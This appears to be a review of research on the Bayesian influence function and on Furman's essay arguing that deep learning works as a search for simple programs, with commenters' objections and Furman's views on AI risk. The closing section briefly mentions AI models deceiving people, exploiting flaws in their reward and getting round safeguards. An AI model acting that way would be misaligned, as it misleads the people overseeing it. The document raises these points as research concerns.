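Some of the best evidence for the BIF comes from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues, including Adam and Hoogland (2025). They tracked the BIF throughout training in a small deep linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, the dog example hindered learning about the sparrow. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern, and briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its BIF peaked. These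 experiments provide causal evidence, which covariances alone cannot, though only from a very simple network. The results also mean that a score taken at the end of training can miss an example's earlier role.

*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, May 2026) generalizes the loss kernel and uses the result to prove that a family of related covariance estimates converges to the right values as the data grows. The proof covers degenerate models, but it assumes exact samples from the posterior and does not address any bias from SGLD. Their companion primer, *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026), treats the BIF as one case of a wider theory of how models respond to changes in their data. Replacing the loss on an input with a quantity tied to one part of the network shows which parts respond to which patterns in the data.

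Outside researchers have also started to use the BIF. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning teaches language models to decline unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to find influential examples, then deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, and more reliably than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples. BIF scores matched the direction of this change, with the rewritten answers scoring higher than the originals throughout fine-tuning. The failure of reweighting is still a reason for caution about the BIF, which also estimates the effect of a small change in an example's weight.

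The sampler, SGLD, may be the biggest problem in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested it on Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. With the standard pull towards the trained parameters, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on where the sampler went. Ji and colleagues were studying LLC estimates, and the BIF experiments used different settings, so the finding may not fully apply to the BIF. But a covariance computed from models that predict differently from the trained model may provide little information about it. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stay the same, and samples for the BIF could be restricted in a similar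 way.

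## Deep learning as a search for programs, and Furman's views on AI risk

The LLC and the loss kernel describe what a network has learned, but they don't explain why training finds useful solutions. Furman addressed that question in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay they posted on LessWrong on 20 January 2026. They argue that deep learning works because training finds simple algorithms, built from smaller parts, that explain the data. Furman calls this a form of program synthesis, meaning a search through possible programs for one that fits the data.

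Furman does not claim the idea is original and suspects that many people arrived at it independently. They had held a version of it for about three years. Murfet's December 2018 note *Spaces of programs and synthesis* already discussed deep learning and the mathematics of program synthesis. According to Furman, the idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies and in interpretability, but not in machine learning at large. Furman wanted to gather the evidence in one place and work out what a proper theory would need.

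### Solomonoff induction and the meaning of "program"

Furman compares deep learning with Solomonoff induction, an ideal learning method that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the observations so far, giving shorter programs more weight. In the standard version, a program of $\ell$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one.

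Measured in bits, the total prediction error of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of any computable predictor by no more than about the length of that predictor's program. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the excess is at most about 1,000 bits, even over a sequence of a billion entries. Furman prefers this guarantee to a common but circular argument that assumes the data came from a short program. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the known approximations take exponential time. If Furman is right, gradient descent gets similar results by a completely different method, with a practical amount of computation.

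Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd, shows why the limit on inputs matters. A single piece that takes all 20 bits of a string needs a lookup table with about a million rows. Nineteen pieces that each combine two bits need four rows each, or 76 in total. Furman's claim goes beyond the trivial sense in which every network is a program because a computer can run it. They compare the architecture to a chip with a generic grid of logic components, and training to the engineer who configures the grid into a particular circuit.

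Furman supports this definition by arguing that composing small pieces is enough to produce fully general computation, as in Boolean circuits. A commenter objected that a single Boolean circuit is not a universal computer. Furman agreed that universality requires a whole family of circuits, with a rule for generating them, and that the usual definition of this rule already assumes a Turing machine. The definition is still a sensible working definition, but the theory of computation supports it less than the essay implies.

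### Algorithms inside trained networks

Furman's clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on only some of them, say 30%. It soon gets all the training pairs right while doing no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

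Around the time of the jump, a trigonometric method appears in the weights. The network places each number on a circle, at several different frequencies, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It then scores each possible answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a handful of frequencies $k$. Take 60 + 70, which is 17 modulo 113. For $c = 17$ every cosine equals 1, whatever the frequency. For the wrong answer 18, a frequency of 1 gives 0.998, which barely separates the two answers, but a frequency of 40 gives −0.61. Across several frequencies, only the right answer scores highly every time. Researchers confirmed the method by disabling parts of it.

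The memorised answers and the trigonometric method fit the training data about equally well, so something other than fit must have favoured the method. Furman acknowledges that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, drove the change from memorisation to the method. The example shows that a network can discover an algorithm nobody gave it, but it is weaker evidence that training in general favours algorithms over memorisation.

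The other main example is Inception-v1, a more realistic network. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced the weights between its layers and found that it builds complex detectors out of simpler ones. A neuron that responds to dog heads gets strong input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector combines wheel, window and car body detectors. The network also reuses parts, so the same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings.

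Furman treats these cases as proof that networks can learn programs, but accepts they could be exceptions. Results this clean are rare, and in language models the same kind of work usually explains only a small part of the network. The rest of his evidence is indirect.

### Approximation, generalization and convergence

A textbook theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons. The trouble is how many it needs. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that approximating every function of a given smoothness to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of parameters $n$ of at least the order of

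$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ measures smoothness. With an error of 0.1, a smoothness of 2 and 20 inputs, the exponent is −10 and the scale is $10^{10}$ parameters. With 40 inputs it is $10^{20}$, and a one-megapixel image has about a million inputs. The bound covers methods whose parameters vary continuously with the target function. Very deep networks can manage with fewer parameters if researchers drop this condition, but the number still grows exponentially with the inputs.

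Since real networks classify images with far fewer parameters, the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is composition. A network can imitate any Boolean circuit of reasonable size with a reasonable number of neurons, so a problem with an efficient program also has an efficient network. The Poggio Lab at MIT gives a broader result from 2024 in its slides on *Approximation theory*, showing that deep, sparsely connected networks can approximate every efficiently computable function without needing exponentially many parameters. Other theorems describe functions that small deep networks can represent, but that shallow networks can represent only if they are exponentially larger. These tend to be functions that a computer would work out step by step.

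Furman had made this argument in April 2023, in the post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, which came out of the MATS programme. The post also considers a rival explanation, that real-world functions are mostly smooth and networks are good at smooth functions. It rejects this as incomplete because shallow networks have the same advantage and changing the neurons' activation function can remove it. The earlier post is also more cautious in warning that a network may be able to represent a function without being able to learn it, and it gives examples of fractal-like functions that deep networks can express but don't learn in practice. This limits the approximation argument, which shows that a network can represent good programs but not that training will find them.

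Furman's argument from generalization starts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained the same image classifier on real labels and on random ones. It fitted both, but did well on new images only after training on the real labels. Capacity cannot explain the difference, since it was the same each time. On Furman's account, a simple program explains the real labels and training finds it, while only something like a lookup table can fit the random ones. The same preference for simplicity would explain why adding parameters usually helps, since a larger search space need not lead to a more complicated result.

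Networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, also often converge on internal representations that a simple linear map can turn into one another. Early filters in vision networks resemble the responses of neurons in the primate visual cortex. Furman suggests that different searches are finding the same few good programs, but acknowledges that the training method itself might steer networks towards similar solutions. In that case, convergence would reveal more about gradient descent than about the problems.

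All of this fits the hypothesis, but most of it would also fit the weaker claim that training prefers solutions that are simple in some sense. Only the approximation argument and the circuits point to composition in particular.

### How a continuous space could hold programs

The essay leaves two problems open. One is what it means for a setting of the weights to contain a program. The program has to be the mechanism, not just the input-output behaviour, because a lookup table with 12,769 entries and the trigonometric method give the same answers to every modular addition. But programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously. If the weights move gradually from a program with a certain subroutine to one without it, the network's behaviour changes smoothly, so there seems to be no particular point at which the subroutine disappears.

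Furman expects degeneracy to help here. A simple case is a model with one neuron that computes

$$f(x) = x + a\tanh(bx)$$

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. As $a$ shrinks to zero, the output changes smoothly. But at exactly $a = 0$ the weight $b$ stops having any effect, and the model behaves like a smaller one without the neuron. So there is a sharp boundary after all, in the number of directions in which the weights can move freely. Algebraic geometry studies sets with this kind of structure, and SLT connects them to learning. Furman credits Murfet and several of his current and former students with these ideas, and does not develop the mathematics in the essay. In the comments they explain that they had meant to write about the mathematics all along. The essay was supposed to be a short preface, but it took more than 100 hours.

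### How gradient descent could find them

The other problem is why training would favour simple programs, and how it finds them so cheaply. Furman begins by splitting the loss in two:

$$L(w) = \ell(f_w)$$

The weights $w$ determine a function $f_w$, and $\ell$ measures how far that function is from the data. $\ell$ is usually simple and bowl-shaped, and it is the same for methods that work much less well, such as fitting polynomials. Furman concludes that the map from weights to functions probably explains why deep learning works better. The argument assumes that details such as the choice of optimizer are secondary, and Furman says it is not airtight.

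If it holds, degeneracy affects training directly. The loss has no slope in a degenerate direction, so gradient descent does not move the parameters along it. In the model above, both slopes are zero at $a = b = 0$, so training that starts there never switches the neuron on. If training starts close by, the slopes are small and the neuron switches on slowly. Furman told a commenter that this is how they think degeneracy affects gradient descent. Bayesian learning does not follow slopes, but it also favours degenerate solutions, because more of the parameter space lies close to them. A low LLC indicates this larger volume. The example shows that gradient descent delays adding new parts, but not that it stops at the simplest program that fits.

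Furman also suggests that gradient descent could build a program up step by step, without searching through all possible programs, if programs that share parts lie near each other and simple programs lie on the way to complex ones. Furman calls this idea speculative and imprecise. It fits the deep linear networks that Furman and Lau studied, which learned in jumps while their LLC rose. But those networks compute only a matrix, which is far from learning an algorithm.

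### Objections in the essay and its comments

If networks learn programs, one might expect interpretability researchers to find them more often, but they usually find single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Furman answers with a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games. Probing and disabling single transistors did not reveal how the microprocessor worked, even though it was certainly running programs. Furman argues that neurons, like transistors, may be the wrong level to look at. This is a good reason not to treat messy findings as a refutation, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because clean circuits count in its favour while messy networks don't count against it. Until someone can define a network's program precisely, it's unclear what evidence would show that there isn't one.

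A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab objected to the name because program synthesis is already an established field, about 60 years old, in which brute-force search is a standard technique. The commenter suggested "program induction" and at first took the essay to be making the familiar point that fitting programs is a kind of curve fitting. Furman replied that they were claiming the reverse, that what looks like curve fitting is behaving like Solomonoff induction. Furman kept "synthesis" because they expect gradient descent to construct programs gradually. After rereading the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", the commenter found the thesis clear and was surprised that many people didn't already believe it. The commenter expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest.

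Artemy Kolchinsky questioned whether the hypothesis needs programs at all. Kolchinsky pointed out that a network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture and precision take the same number of bits to write down. How well a network does on new data depends only on the function it computes, so Kolchinsky suggested it might be clearer to say that training finds simple *functions*. Furman replied that the parameters determine an effective program, which can be much simpler than the parameter count suggests, and that this program determines the function. Gradient descent acts on the network's particular implementation, so two networks that compute the same function can learn differently.

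The reply is easy to check in a model that multiplies its input by $ab$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ compute the same function. But a small gradient step changes $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the second learns about 50 times as fast. Kolchinsky accepted the point but maintained that the claim to be explained is still about functions. Furman largely agreed, and added that real-world tasks must also have simple solutions, which is a fact about the world, not networks. Both seem right, because a theory of what networks learn can be about functions even though explaining how they learn it requires considering the implementation.

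A commenter called Mixa raised the most serious difficulty, which was sparse parity. Suppose the correct answer is the parity of 10 particular bits out of 100. Naming those bits takes fewer than 70 bits of information, so the program is very short. A Bayesian learner that could check every choice of 10 bits would normally need only about 50 random examples to find the right one. By Mixa's account, a network trained by gradient descent needs computation of the order of $n^k$ for $k$ bits out of $n$, which here is $10^{20}$. If the examples contain no errors, linear algebra solves the problem quickly with a little over 100 of them, so the difficulty comes from the training method rather than the task. Mixa also recalled a paper, which they could no longer find, on networks that had to combine several simple image judgements by parity. The networks could learn to combine only around four judgements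 without feedback on each one, but up to 20 with it.

Furman agreed and gave a further example. Pseudorandom functions are short programs whose outputs no reasonably fast method can tell from random ones. Gradient descent is a reasonably fast method, so it cannot learn them without breaking the cryptography that relies on them. A Bayesian learner could, because a large enough network can contain such a program in its weights. Furman acknowledged that Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ substantially, and that the essay did not treat the difference properly. When Kolchinsky asked whether networks might tend to learn some functions simply because random weights compute them more often, Furman guessed that this could be about 80% of the explanation, with the rest depending on how training proceeds.

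These examples rule out a simple version of the hypothesis, in which training finds the shortest program that fits. They also contradict the essay's statement that networks "can learn whatever structure is there". They are consistent with another version, in which training finds simple programs that it can reach through a series of small improvements. This version is close to Furman's own suggestion about paths, and it makes the comparison with Solomonoff induction less exact.

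### Furman's views on AI risk

In the 2026 comments, Furman concluded from the hypothesis that if deep learning approximates an ideal learner, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling on what larger models can do, although limited data or efficiency could still hold them back. In the Future of Life Institute profile (probably late 2025 or later), Furman calls it increasingly plausible that AI is among the largest threats to humanity's survival. Furman adds that many reasonable people expect even superintelligent AI to turn out well, and hopes they are right.

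In the same profile, Furman traces most of the technical failures they worry about, including deception, to ignorance of how AI models work. Developers shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data and rewards, and Furman grants that this has had moderate success. But developers have little besides intuition for predicting whether a model will deceive people or exploit flaws in its reward, or whether their safeguards would hold against a model with bad aims. This reliance on intuition is the basis for the comparison with loading an aeroplane by eye.

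Furman hopes that research can do for AI what thermodynamics did for steam power, which went from dangerous and unreliable to safe and well understood. Inspections and boiler codes also did much to prevent steam explosions, which supports another of Furman's views in the profile, that reducing AI risk takes political and social progress as well as technical work, and that their own research addresses only one of many needs.

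In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, Furman is sceptical that linear features will be enough to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. Many interpretability researchers think that a network represents each concept as a linear feature, meaning a direction in the space of its neurons' activity, and they use tools called sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Furman still thinks the idea captures something real about models, and that the tools are useful to people who know their limits.

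In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Furman also defended doing safety research before the most dangerous systems exist. They agreed that older alignment research had probably been less useful, because nobody knew what kind of system would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). But they strongly disagreed that this was still a problem, arguing that if deep learning leads there, what researchers learn about today's networks should carry over at least in part. Furman did not necessarily accept that empirical research is better than theory, but thought that theory without experiments to correct it was risky.
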